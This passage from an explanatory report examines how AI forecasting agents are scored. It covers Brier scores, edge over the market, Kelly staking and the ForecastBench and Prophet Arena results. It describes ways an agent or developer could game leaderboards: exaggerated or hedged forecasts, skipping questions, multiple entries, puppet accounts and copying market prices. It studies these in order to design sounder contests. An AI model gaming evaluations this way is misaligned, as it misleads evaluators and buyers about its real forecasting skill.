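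The Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster above the uninformative one. The uninformative forecaster scores 0.0099, all of it from the uncertainty term. For the informed forecaster, reliability error adds 0.0005 to that term and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, giving a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.0085.

Calibration does matter to people who act on the forecasts directly. Yang and colleagues describe a forecaster that always reports 0 or 1 and is occasionally wrong. Its Brier score is excellent, but a gambler who took its certainty literally would bet everything each time and eventually lose it all. This problem is fairly easy to fix, because anyone with the forecaster's record could see that its "100%" means 99% and adjust for it, but no adjustment can extract information from the forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance.

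On 1,367 Prophet Arena events that resolved before 11 October 2025, all five models that Yang and colleagues highlight were better calibrated than the market price. Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, by 0.003, which was within the margin of error. Better discrimination presumably offset the market's worse calibration.

### How base rates skew averages

An agent that knows only how often a type of event happens (its base rate, b) can report b and expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so even perfect foresight about the rarer event can improve the expected score by only 0.0475.

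Paleka and colleagues work through a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 coin-toss questions. One agent predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, so it averages (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second agent wins with the lower score, although a government worried about coups or epidemics would much rather have the first.

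For the same reason, organisers can safely compare Brier scores only when agents have answered the same questions. When Yang and colleagues cut sport from a much larger share of their questions to a quarter, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128, even though its forecasts were the same. That change is as large as the gap between the best and worst of their five highlighted models on the original set, although the order of the five did not change. An agent that is allowed to skip questions can also improve its average by skipping the uncertain ones.

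### Edge over the market

Scoring agents by their edge over the market removes much of this problem. For an agent's forecast p, a market price m and an outcome x of 1 or 0, the edge on one question is (m − x)² − (p − x)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the average edge over all the questions the Alpha Score.

They describe the Alpha Score as strictly proper but print a proof only for the Brier score. The missing step is short. The expected edge is the market's expected Brier score minus the agent's:

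[(m − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (m − q)² − (p − q)².

The uncertainty term cancels, so the question's inherent unpredictability does not affect the agent's expected edge. If the agent cannot affect the reference price m, then (m − q)² is fixed and the agent maximises its expected edge by reporting p = q. An agent that can move m can also raise its score by doing so. Even an honest agent with correct beliefs earns only a small reward. If the market price is 0.60 and the true chance is 0.70, its expected edge is 0.01.

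Organisers should subtract the market's score rather than divide by it. Weather forecasters often use a skill score, which is 1 minus the agent's score divided by a reference score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper. Suppose the market price is 0.60, the agent believes 0.70, and only one question counts. The market's Brier score will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so dividing by it makes the agent's error count for more when the event happens. The agent gets its best expected skill score by reporting 0.84. The incentive to misreport fades when organisers divide one average by another over many independent questions, but subtraction avoids it entirely.

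The Murphy split also applies to edge. The uncertainty term is the same for the agent and the market, so an agent can beat the market only through better discrimination or better calibration. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect nearly all of an agent's edge to come from discrimination, because busy markets are already well calibrated. The models in Prophet Arena were better calibrated than the market, which does not fit this expectation well, though Prophet Arena is not limited to the busiest contracts.

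### Hanson's market scoring rule

A proper score can also determine how much money a trader receives. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which a sponsor posts an opening probability and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. A trader who does this receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. This works like edge over the market, with the previous trader's report as the reference price and the log score in place of the Brier score.

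Suppose the market's current probability is 0.60 and each unit of log score is worth $100. A trader who moves the probability to 0.70 gains 100 × ln(0.70/0.60) = $15.42 if the event happens and loses 100 × ln(0.40/0.30) = $28.77 if it does not. If she believes the chance is 70%, she expects to make $2.16. She would expect to make only $1.60 by moving it to 0.65, and to lose $0.66 by moving it to 0.80, so she does best by moving it to exactly what she believes.

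The same trade is equivalent to buying about 44 Yes contracts from an automatic dealer that raises its price as she buys, so she does not need to find another trader who disagrees with her. The sponsor's loss is also limited. When the traders' payments are added up, the scores of the intermediate figures cancel, and the sponsor pays only the difference between the last figure's score and the first's. For a yes/no question that opens at 0.50, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = $69.31.

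Hanson's guarantee of honesty does not apply to the order books that Kalshi and Polymarket run. If contracts are on offer at $0.60, a trader who cares only about average profit will want to buy as many as she can afford, whether she believes the chance is 61% or 99%. Her purchase shows that her belief is above the price, but not how far above.

A less accurate forecaster can therefore make more money. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true chance is 0.60 and the price is $0.50. Model A forecasts 0.45 and model B forecasts 0.90. A's forecast is closer to the true chance and has the better expected Brier score (0.26 against 0.33, where lower is better). But A buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while B buys Yes and makes 10 cents.

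Trading profit would match the Brier score if the price were random. Suppose a dealer offers an agent one Yes contract at a random price between $0 and $1, with all prices equally likely, and the agent buys whenever the price is below its forecast p. Its average profit is p − p²/2 if the event happens and −p²/2 if it does not. In either case, a Brier score that is 0.10 lower means 5 cents more profit. An agent whose forecast was higher than its actual belief would sometimes buy at prices it believed too high. An exchange offers contracts at only a few prices close together, so exaggeration reduces the agent's expected profit only when those prices fall between its belief and its forecast.

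### How much to stake

Profit also depends on how much the agent bets. A well-known answer is the Kelly rule, published in 1956 by John Kelly of Bell Labs, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's money. If an agent spends a fraction f of its bankroll on Yes contracts at price m, its bankroll is multiplied by 1 − f + f/m if it wins and by 1 − f if it loses. The rule chooses f to maximise

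q ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

Setting the slope to zero gives f = (q − m)/(1 − m) when q is above m. For a belief of q = 0.70 and a price of m = $0.60, f is 0.10/0.40, or 25% of the bankroll. An agent with $1,000 would spend $250 on about 417 contracts and finish with about $1,167 if they pay out or $750 if they don't.

These results multiply the bankroll by 0.70/0.60 if the event happens and by 0.30/0.40 if it does not, the same ratios as in Hanson's market. The logarithm of a Kelly bettor's growth therefore equals its log score minus the market's, which is a proper measure of edge. So profit can measure forecasting properly if every agent follows the Kelly rule and can buy all it wants at the quoted price without fees.

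Agents with different risk tolerances expect different profits from the same belief. If the true chance is 70%, the Kelly bettor expects to make about $42 on its $1,000. A more cautious agent that stakes half as much expects $21, and one that cares only about average profit stakes everything and expects $167. The all-in agent has a 97% chance of going broke within ten such bets, but it may well finish first in a short contest. Yang and colleagues derive the best stake for a range of risk tolerances. The "average return" they report for Prophet Arena uses the all-in strategy, with $1 on every contract, so the forecast affects it only by being above or below the market price.

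An observer also cannot work out what an agent believes from what it stakes. A stake of 25% of the bankroll at a price of $0.60 could come from a Kelly bettor who puts the probability at 70%, or from one who puts it at 80% and halves every stake for safety. Position limits make the inference harder. Under Prediction Arena's 15% cap, a Kelly bettor facing a price of $0.60 would make the same bet at any belief from 66% up.

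### Wrong rulings

A Kelly bettor that is certain of an outcome stakes all its money on it, so it can lose everything if the organisers record the wrong result. The log score is also vulnerable to such mistakes. If an agent gives 99.99% to something that happens and the organisers record that it did not, the penalty is 9.2. Over 100 questions, this mistake adds 0.092 to the agent's average log penalty but only 0.01 to its average Brier score.

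Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Paleka and colleagues mention that there have been repeated mistaken or controversial rulings on Polymarket, and that a search-based system wrongly resolved 1–5% of automatically generated questions.

An agent can protect its score from wrong rulings by predicting the recorded ruling instead of the event. Suppose 2% of rulings are wrong at random and an event has a 99.9% chance of happening. The chance of a recorded yes is then about 97.9%. Reporting 0.979 instead of 0.999 cuts the expected log penalty from 0.146 to 0.102, but improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

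A cruder defence is clamping, where the agent never reports a probability below some floor t or above 1 − t. Paleka and colleagues calculate that the best floor is t = 2η/(1 + 2η) when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of rulings is wrong. If 2% of rulings are wrong, the floor is about 3.8%. In their model, clamping reduces the average penalty of 0.52 by only 0.0008, because few of the forecasts are near 0 or 1. The gain would be much larger on a set full of long shots, where a few wrong rulings by the organisers could let an agent that clamps beat a better-informed one that honestly reports 0.1%.

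## Can a leaderboard be won without forecasting better?

An agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting what it believes, but doing so does not always give it the best chance of finishing first. If only first place brings a prize or publicity, coming last is no worse than coming second, so an agent can gain from a gamble that makes its expected score worse.

Suppose ten agents answer 100 questions about what the next government will do, and every answer depends on who wins a 50/50 election. Nine agents report 0.5 on every question and get a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins, where lower is better. The tenth picks a candidate and answers as if that candidate were certain to win, so it scores 0 if the candidate wins and 1 otherwise. Its expected score is 0.50, twice the others', yet it comes first half the time. If it had also reported 0.5, all ten would have tied, and a random tie-break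 would have given it a 10% chance of first place.

Ranking the agents by their edge over the market would not change this, because subtracting each agent's score from the same market score leaves their order unchanged.

The tenth agent could win just as often with a much smaller distortion. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49 would also beat nine agents that report 0.5 whenever its candidate won, and its expected score would be only 0.2501. But a rival that gave the same candidate 0.52 would finish ahead of it if that candidate won, so every agent that wants to win has a reason to distort its forecasts more than the others do.

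Adding more questions does not make a leaderboard harder to win by luck if they all depend on the same event. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss sets the chance of every event at either 75% or 25%. The best possible forecast is 50% for every event, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). A rival that always reports 75% expects to score 0.1875 if the chance is 75% and 0.4375 if it is 25%, so it does worse on average. But if a second rival always reports 25%, one of the two will almost always beat the 50% forecast, and adding questions makes this more certain.

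Paleka and colleagues imagine a model asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics in 2025. A model that reported its true uncertainty would make a forecast for each possible winner of the presidential election and average them, weighted by each candidate's chances, but a model that assumed one winner would have a better chance of topping the ranking. When organisers compare many models with different biases, the top model's lead is therefore probably due in part to overconfidence in outcomes that happened to occur.

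### Exaggeration and caution on unrelated questions

An agent may also gain by exaggerating when the questions are unrelated. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one question. One believes the event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reports anything above 90%, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. The paper also summarises a 2007 analysis by Lichtendahl and Winkler of two forecasters who each cared about both their own score and beating the other. Forecasters who wanted to beat their rival typically did best by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believed.

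A single exaggerated forecast matters less when a tournament has more questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a tournament of five questions about numerical quantities, in which a forecaster who knew the true odds faced 30 rivals. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when honest, 16.2% when distorting one forecast and 17.3% when distorting two. The two figures for distorted forecasts are the best results from a search over many distortions, so they probably overstate the gain slightly. With about ten questions, the incentive to distort one forecast was much weaker.

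A clear leader in a forecasting competition can improve its chance of winning by being too cautious. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves this, contradicting a widespread belief among forecasters that honesty becomes the best policy once there are enough questions. Suppose the leader knows that each of nine independent events has a 90% chance, while its rivals know nothing and report 0.5. If the leader reports 0.90 for each event, it needs at least seven to happen to win, which has a 94.7% chance. If it reports 0.70, it needs only six, and its chance of winning rises to 99.2%, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

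Adding questions never removes this incentive, but it soon makes it too small to matter. Across 100 such questions, an honest leader would almost never lose. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will stay close to honest if each thinks it could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

### Do people or AI models play to win?

Some people have openly won forecasting contests by means other than better forecasting. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year on US college basketball. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance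 that each was correct, and favoured predictions that few competitors were likely to share.

None of this research documents an AI developer or model doing the same. Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether language models did so. To do so, a model would have to assume the same election winner in all its answers, and models at the time were not very consistent.

The effect can occur without anyone intending it. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who happen to follow a rewarded strategy rise to the top, and that others learn from the scores. If a developer tests twenty versions of an agent on last month's questions and keeps the one that came first, that version may only have happened to guess an election correctly.

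### Drawing the winner by lottery

Organisers could pay every agent according to its score instead of its rank. But Witkowski and colleagues note that a single large prize attracts more attention. Organisers also cannot divide the publicity from first place in proportion to Brier scores.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks its winner without any randomness. They therefore propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). For n agents, it works as follows:

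1. The organisers score each agent on each question as 1 minus its Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. They give every agent a starting chance of 1/n.
3. They add 1/n times the difference between the agent's score and its rivals' average score, which lowers the chance if the agent did worse.
4. They average each agent's chances over all the questions and draw one winner.

In the election example, an agent that backs one candidate scores 1 if it guesses right, while its rivals score 0.75, and its chance of the prize is 12.5%. If it guesses wrong, it scores 0 and its chance falls to 2.5%. Its average chance is 7.5%, lower than the 10% it would get by reporting 0.5. Because an agent's forecast does not affect its rivals' scores, its chance of winning rises linearly with its own score, so it does best by reporting honestly.

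ELF's drawback is that it usually gives the prize to an agent other than the best one. With n agents, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so a perfect forecaster facing nine agents that are always certain and always wrong wins only 20% of the time.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best agent almost certainly wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if the agents can learn nothing about one question from the outcome of another, and the election example doesn't meet that condition. An agent that backs the right candidate there has a 12.5% chance of winning each lottery, against 9.7% for each rival. With enough questions, that agent would again nearly always come first.

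*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single draw to reduce the number of questions needed. An agent with a total score of S gets tickets in proportion to e^(ηS), where the organisers choose η to control how much accuracy counts. When η is small, one question hardly changes an agent's chances, so the agent has little to gain by gambling on it. At η = 0.01, an agent never benefits from reporting a probability more than 4 percentage points from its belief. But an agent whose average Brier score is 0.02 better than a rival's over 1,000 questions gets only 22% more tickets. A higher η would favour the better agent more strongly but weaken the guarantee of honesty.

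The number of questions needed to pick a near-best agent grows slightly faster than the number of agents under the lottery-per-question method, but only with the logarithm of that number under the weighted draw. Even with the weighted draw, the proof requires about 166,000 independent questions to be 95% sure of picking one of 100 agents that is within 0.1 Brier points of the best. FutureX, at about 500 questions a week, would take more than six years to produce that many. The 0.1 margin is also larger than the 0.033 gap between the best and worst of the four frontier agents that Liptay and colleagues compared. If questions come in related groups, such as congressional races in the same state, the number required in the 2023 proof by Frongillo and colleagues grows with the square of the group size.

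A lottery can be a fair way to award a prize, but people read a leaderboard to find out which agent forecasts best. If organisers publish the scores next to the lottery result, the top scorer will get the publicity and entrants will again have an incentive to gamble.

### Several test periods and risk-adjusted scores

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing agents in several separate periods. Organisers have to change both the forecast dates and the dates when the questions resolve, so that no single election affects more than one period.

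Suppose the ten agents forecast ten separate 50/50 elections, one per period. An agent that treats its chosen candidate as certain now beats the others only if it guesses wrong at most twice. It has a 5.5% chance of doing so, compared with a 10% chance of winning if it reports honestly. A slight exaggeration still improves its chance of winning, but does little harm because the forecasts stay close to the truth. An agent that reports 0.51 and 0.49 comes first whenever it guesses right more often than wrong, which happens 38% of the time.

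Paleka and colleagues have backtests in mind, where past periods are available immediately. A live test would take longer because it would have to wait for each new election.

Paleka and colleagues also suggest borrowing risk-adjusted returns from finance, which account for how much an investor's results vary. A common version divides the average return by the standard deviation of returns. Organisers could do the same with an agent's edge over the market, but they would have to measure how that edge varies between periods. Within one period, if market prices are also 0.50, an agent that guesses the election correctly has an edge of exactly 0.25 on all 100 questions, and the gamble looks free of risk because its results do not vary.

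This ratio is also not a proper score, because an agent can raise it by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. Suppose the market price is 0.60 and the agent believes the probability is 0.70. If it reports 0.70, its expected edge is 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.092, for a ratio of 0.11. If it reports 0.61, its expected edge falls to 0.0019, but the standard deviation falls further, to 0.0092, so the ratio nearly doubles to 0.21.

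### Extra entries and skipped questions

A developer that can enter two agents can have each one back a different candidate in the election, and one of them is sure to beat the nine honest rivals. Covering every combination of ten independent toss-ups would take 1,024 entries, but even a few extra entries improve the developer's odds. ELF makes the problem worse because every entry starts with an equal chance of winning. A developer that entered ten copies of an agent against nine equally good rivals would win 53% of the time.

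Sempere and Lawsen describe another use for extra accounts. On forecasting platforms that compare each user with the average user, someone could create puppet accounts that make bad forecasts, which would lower the average and make the main account look better. This would not affect the main account's edge over the market, as long as the puppets do not trade.

Sempere and Lawsen also work out which questions a forecaster should skip to improve its average Brier score. If its average is p(1 − p), it should skip every question with a true chance between p and 1 − p, even if it knows that chance exactly. For an average of 0.16, that means skipping everything between 20% and 80%. Skipping questions can also raise an agent's average edge. If the market puts an event at 5% and the event is certain not to happen, a perfect forecast gives an edge of only 0.0025, so answering would lower the average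 of an agent now at 0.01. Organisers can require an answer to every question, or score a skipped question as if the agent had forecast the market price, which gives an edge of zero.

If agents can revise their forecasts, the way organisers average scores over time can also reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves No. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of the score, and the forecaster can report zero for the rest of the year. The forecaster therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks instead of 10%. Organisers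 can fix this by weighting each question by the share of its full period that it stayed open.

Forecasters can improve their ranking by copying rivals, even if they know nothing about the question. Suppose two forecasters report 0.20 and 0.80 and a third reports their average, 0.50. Whatever happens, the first two average a Brier score of 0.34 and the copier gets 0.25, where lower is better. On a platform that adds up points for beating the average score, the copier gains on every question where the others disagree. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that a new user could reach its top 100 within a few months just by repeating the community's median forecast.

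### What sealed forecasts and public records prevent

Foresight Arena seals forecasts until after the deadline, a procedure called commit-reveal. This stops an agent from copying a rival in the same round, or from seeing the other forecasts and then submitting a slightly more extreme one. An agent can still copy the market price or bet everything on one election. It can also guess what its rivals will submit, as Landgraf did, and the public record of their earlier forecasts makes this easier.

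Sealing also lets an agent avoid a bad score by leaving its forecast unopened if news after the deadline suggests the forecast was wrong. Submissions are publicly visible on the blockchain, so organisers can give unopened forecasts the worst possible score, but they have to announce that rule in advance.

In the system Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, a developer could run twenty agents under unconnected blockchain addresses and show buyers only the best record. Anyone with an address can register an agent, the organisers pay the transaction fees, and the limit of one forecast per round applies to each agent, not each developer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that nobody can falsify an agent's record or report it selectively, but this is true only for a buyer who already knows which agent to look up and can see its bad rounds, which the developer cannot delete. A developer could also enter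 five different contests and advertise only the one it won, as Sempere and Lawsen warn that human forecasters can. To stop developers from choosing among their own agents afterwards, organisers would have to check who is behind each entry and make every developer name its main agent before the round begins. They would then have to give up open registration, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present as one of the system's main advantages.

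## Does a good score show more than copying the market price?

In a live test, the outcome is unknown when the agent makes its forecast, but a good forecast is often already public. If a Polymarket contract costs 90 cents, an agent can report 90% and score about as well as the traders who set the price, without considering the event.

Copying is also hard to beat. Because the Brier score squares errors, copying a price that is typically 3 percentage points from the true chance adds only 0.0009 to an agent's expected score. An agent that makes its own forecasts and is typically 10 points off adds 0.01, so it ranks below the copier even though, unlike the copier, it could forecast events that have no market.

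### How ForecastBench uses prices

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench offers the most evidence on copying, because the institute runs the same models with and without market prices in their prompts. Every two weeks it issues 500 questions, half of them market questions and half dataset questions, and the two halves count equally. The market questions come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Where a site has no market, the institute treats its users' combined forecast as the price. A program generates the dataset questions from share prices, economic statistics, counts of riots and protests, and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later.

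*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, from July 2024. Ten days before the deadline, the institute wrote the questions and recorded the price for each market question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions improved from 0.133 without this price to 0.107 with it. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 either way, so the price accounted for all of its overall improvement.

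These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of copying, because some of the market questions were still open and the institute scored forecasts on those against the crowd's latest forecast. On these questions, an agent that repeats the crowd's forecast looks accurate until that forecast changes.

In October 2025 the institute reported that several models were copying market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Staying this close to the price made it the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. The institute now keeps a Baseline leaderboard, for models without prices or tools, and a Tournament leaderboard,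 where prompts include the price and outside teams may enter any system.

Agents join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions in the Tournament, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the agent's Brier score. A negative result means the agent beat the market. Foresight Arena's Alpha Score makes a similar comparison. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

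Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown these results as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper and later withdrew the claim. On a single question the index is equivalent to the linear score, which rewards exaggeration, but this incentive almost disappears over hundreds of unrelated questions.

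### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. This result carries more weight than earlier claims of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from August, argues that those claims are unreliable because they came from backtests.

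The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. With p-values this high, the data don't establish a difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but they don't establish that the forecasters are equally good either.

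Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions suit a machine that can look up figures and calculate base rates.

The institute cautions that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison is an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap, and says the results fit AI matching the superforecasters better than AI beating them.

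On market questions, the extrapolation compares the superforecasters' edge over the market with Cassi's, though the two were measured on entirely different questions. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi beat it by 0.0220 on its own questions, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The difference is under 0.005, far too small to establish who is better. The comparison also assumes that the market was as easy to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have improved since 2024, Cassi's edge is more impressive.

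Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the institute's announcement. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but several of its objections are sound. It points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from July 2024. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better.

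The claim that the superforecasters worked alone is only partly right. Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which 39 superforecasters first answered 20 questions each on their own. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. Each question received only eight forecasts on average, and some received three, so the median came from a small group. Good Judgment's usual practice of discussing questions and updating forecasts over a longer period might well have produced better forecasts.

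Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test what the institute thinks they test. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could answer both largely from sports or climate statistics.

Comparisons between dates are misleading too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters ahead on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August they scored 75.6 on the leaderboard, behind Cassi's 76.6. Neither their forecasts nor their edge over the market had changed. The institute calculates the index by adding the market's average Brier score to each forecaster's adjusted score, then taking the square root. Dominus found that this average had risen by 37% since April as harder questions resolved,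 which lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Metaculus has more recent human forecasts, and Wilson reports that its professional forecasters were statistically tied with the best bots over the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also thinks that AI agents are now close to the best human forecasters, though he argued the opposite a year earlier. He works with an AI forecasting company, so his commercial interest favors AI, while Good Judgment's favors human forecasters. It seems plausible that AI now matches the best human forecasters, but ForecastBench cannot confirm this until people and AI systems answer the same questions again.

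### What a copier would score

Good Judgment's sharpest complaint was that the institute had not said whether its top systems were forecasting independently or restating market prices. Dominus addressed part of this in August 2026 by calculating what an agent would score if it only copied the market price.

An agent that submits the price from the deadline day has an adjusted score of zero, because the institute subtracts that same price's Brier score. Adding back the market's average of 0.0769 and converting to the index, which uses the square root, gives 72.26. But the price in the prompts is ten days older, and its average Brier score is about 0.0076 worse. An agent that copies this older price would score 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

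The institute's published documents support the method. Bastani and colleagues confirm that Tournament prompts contain the market forecast, usually from ten days before the deadline, and that the institute measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues give the same formula for the index. The copier line can be calculated from these rules without trusting Dominus, who is pseudonymous, but the averages are correct only if Dominus processed the public data correctly.

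| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copies the price on the deadline day | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the scores of the institute's own model runs by more than 16 points, but submitting that price unchanged would have scored higher still. Most models in these basic runs cannot look anything up, so without a price they may have no information about the months since their training ended. The gain therefore partly measures the value of up-to-date information, and it doesn't show that a model with good news sources would do as badly without the price.

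Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, about 13 of 527 agents with no edge would appear to beat the market by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which keeps the expected share of significant results that are false at or below 5%.

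Most entries fail to beat copying the market price, but the headline claim that 442 entries did worse than "the price they were handed" is too strong. The test used adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the deadline price, and no prompt contained that price. An agent that perfectly copied the older price in its prompt would have come out 0.0076 behind on average and could have been counted among the 442. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than an agent copying the older price, and 239 (88%) scored no better than one copying the deadline price.

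For the same reason, the finding that no entry reliably beat the market applies only to the deadline price. If the older price was worse than the deadline price by the same amount on Cassi's questions as on average, Cassi's edge over the older price would be closer to 0.030 than 0.022. The deadline price is still a reasonable standard for Cassi, because an agent with web access can look up the latest price before it submits. The institute gave Dominus this reason for using it.

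Cassi and the superforecasters beat the deadline price if each is tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human comparison in 2024, before any scores existed. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. Retesting the best of several hundred entries on largely the same questions does not remove the luck that helped it reach the top.

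A high correlation with the price does not prove copying either. In the same data, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation with the market above 0.95. But half the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will also consider most of those events nearly certain or nearly impossible. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one explained a forecast by writing that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

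An agent's written reasoning can reveal more than its score about whether it copied the market price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which the system was about as accurate as the market. For one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and for another it listed Polymarket among its starting points. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters beat the market on such decisions, for example by holding at 100% before the September 2025 cut while the market was in the low 90s. The evidence for this is thin, because the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year and moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by just 0.006.

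### Prophet Arena with and without prices

Prophet Arena also shows every model the latest price. Yang and colleagues report 2025 results on 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% of them about sport. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market scored 0.187, where lower is better, but the difference was a statistical tie. Copying the price would also produce a tie, so this score alone cannot show that GPT-5 did more than copy the market.

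The betting results are slightly more informative, because Prophet Arena's betting rule depends on where the model disagrees with the market. GPT-5's picks returned 94.3 cents per dollar staked. A forecaster that repeated the market price returned 89.9 cents under the same rule, which is a rough estimate of the return from betting without an opinion. GPT-5's disagreements with the market may therefore have contained some information, but too little to break even, and the two margins of error overlap.

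Yang and colleagues also tested models on 100 of the events with both prices and news, with prices alone, with news alone, and with neither. On average, the models did best with both and worst with neither. With prices alone they did almost as well as with both, though scores varied more from model to model. News helped more on politics than on sport or entertainment. The price already contained most of the useful information, at least in this sample, which was drawn mainly from sport.

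The models also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when traders were almost certain. This could explain why a model that is given the price can still do worse than copying it. If the true chance and the price are both 97% and the model gives 87%, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it had copied the price. On ForecastBench, half the market questions have prices near 0 or 1, so this tendency would noticeably worsen a model's score.

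One sign of independent skill was that several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when forecasts were due long before an event resolved. The market overtook them as the event approached. Traders react to breaking news faster than a model working from a fixed set of reports. But early prices may be less accurate because fewer people have traded, so beating them may take less skill.

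These results are more than a year old and come from models that developers have since replaced, so they cannot show whether current models still add so little information beyond the market price.

### Measuring what a model adds

An agent can have a worse Brier score than the market and still produce forecasts containing information that the market price lacks. Suppose a model's probabilities are always too close to 50% but tend to shift in the right direction when the market is wrong. Its forecasts would be poor on their own, but combining them with the price could give a better forecast than the price alone.

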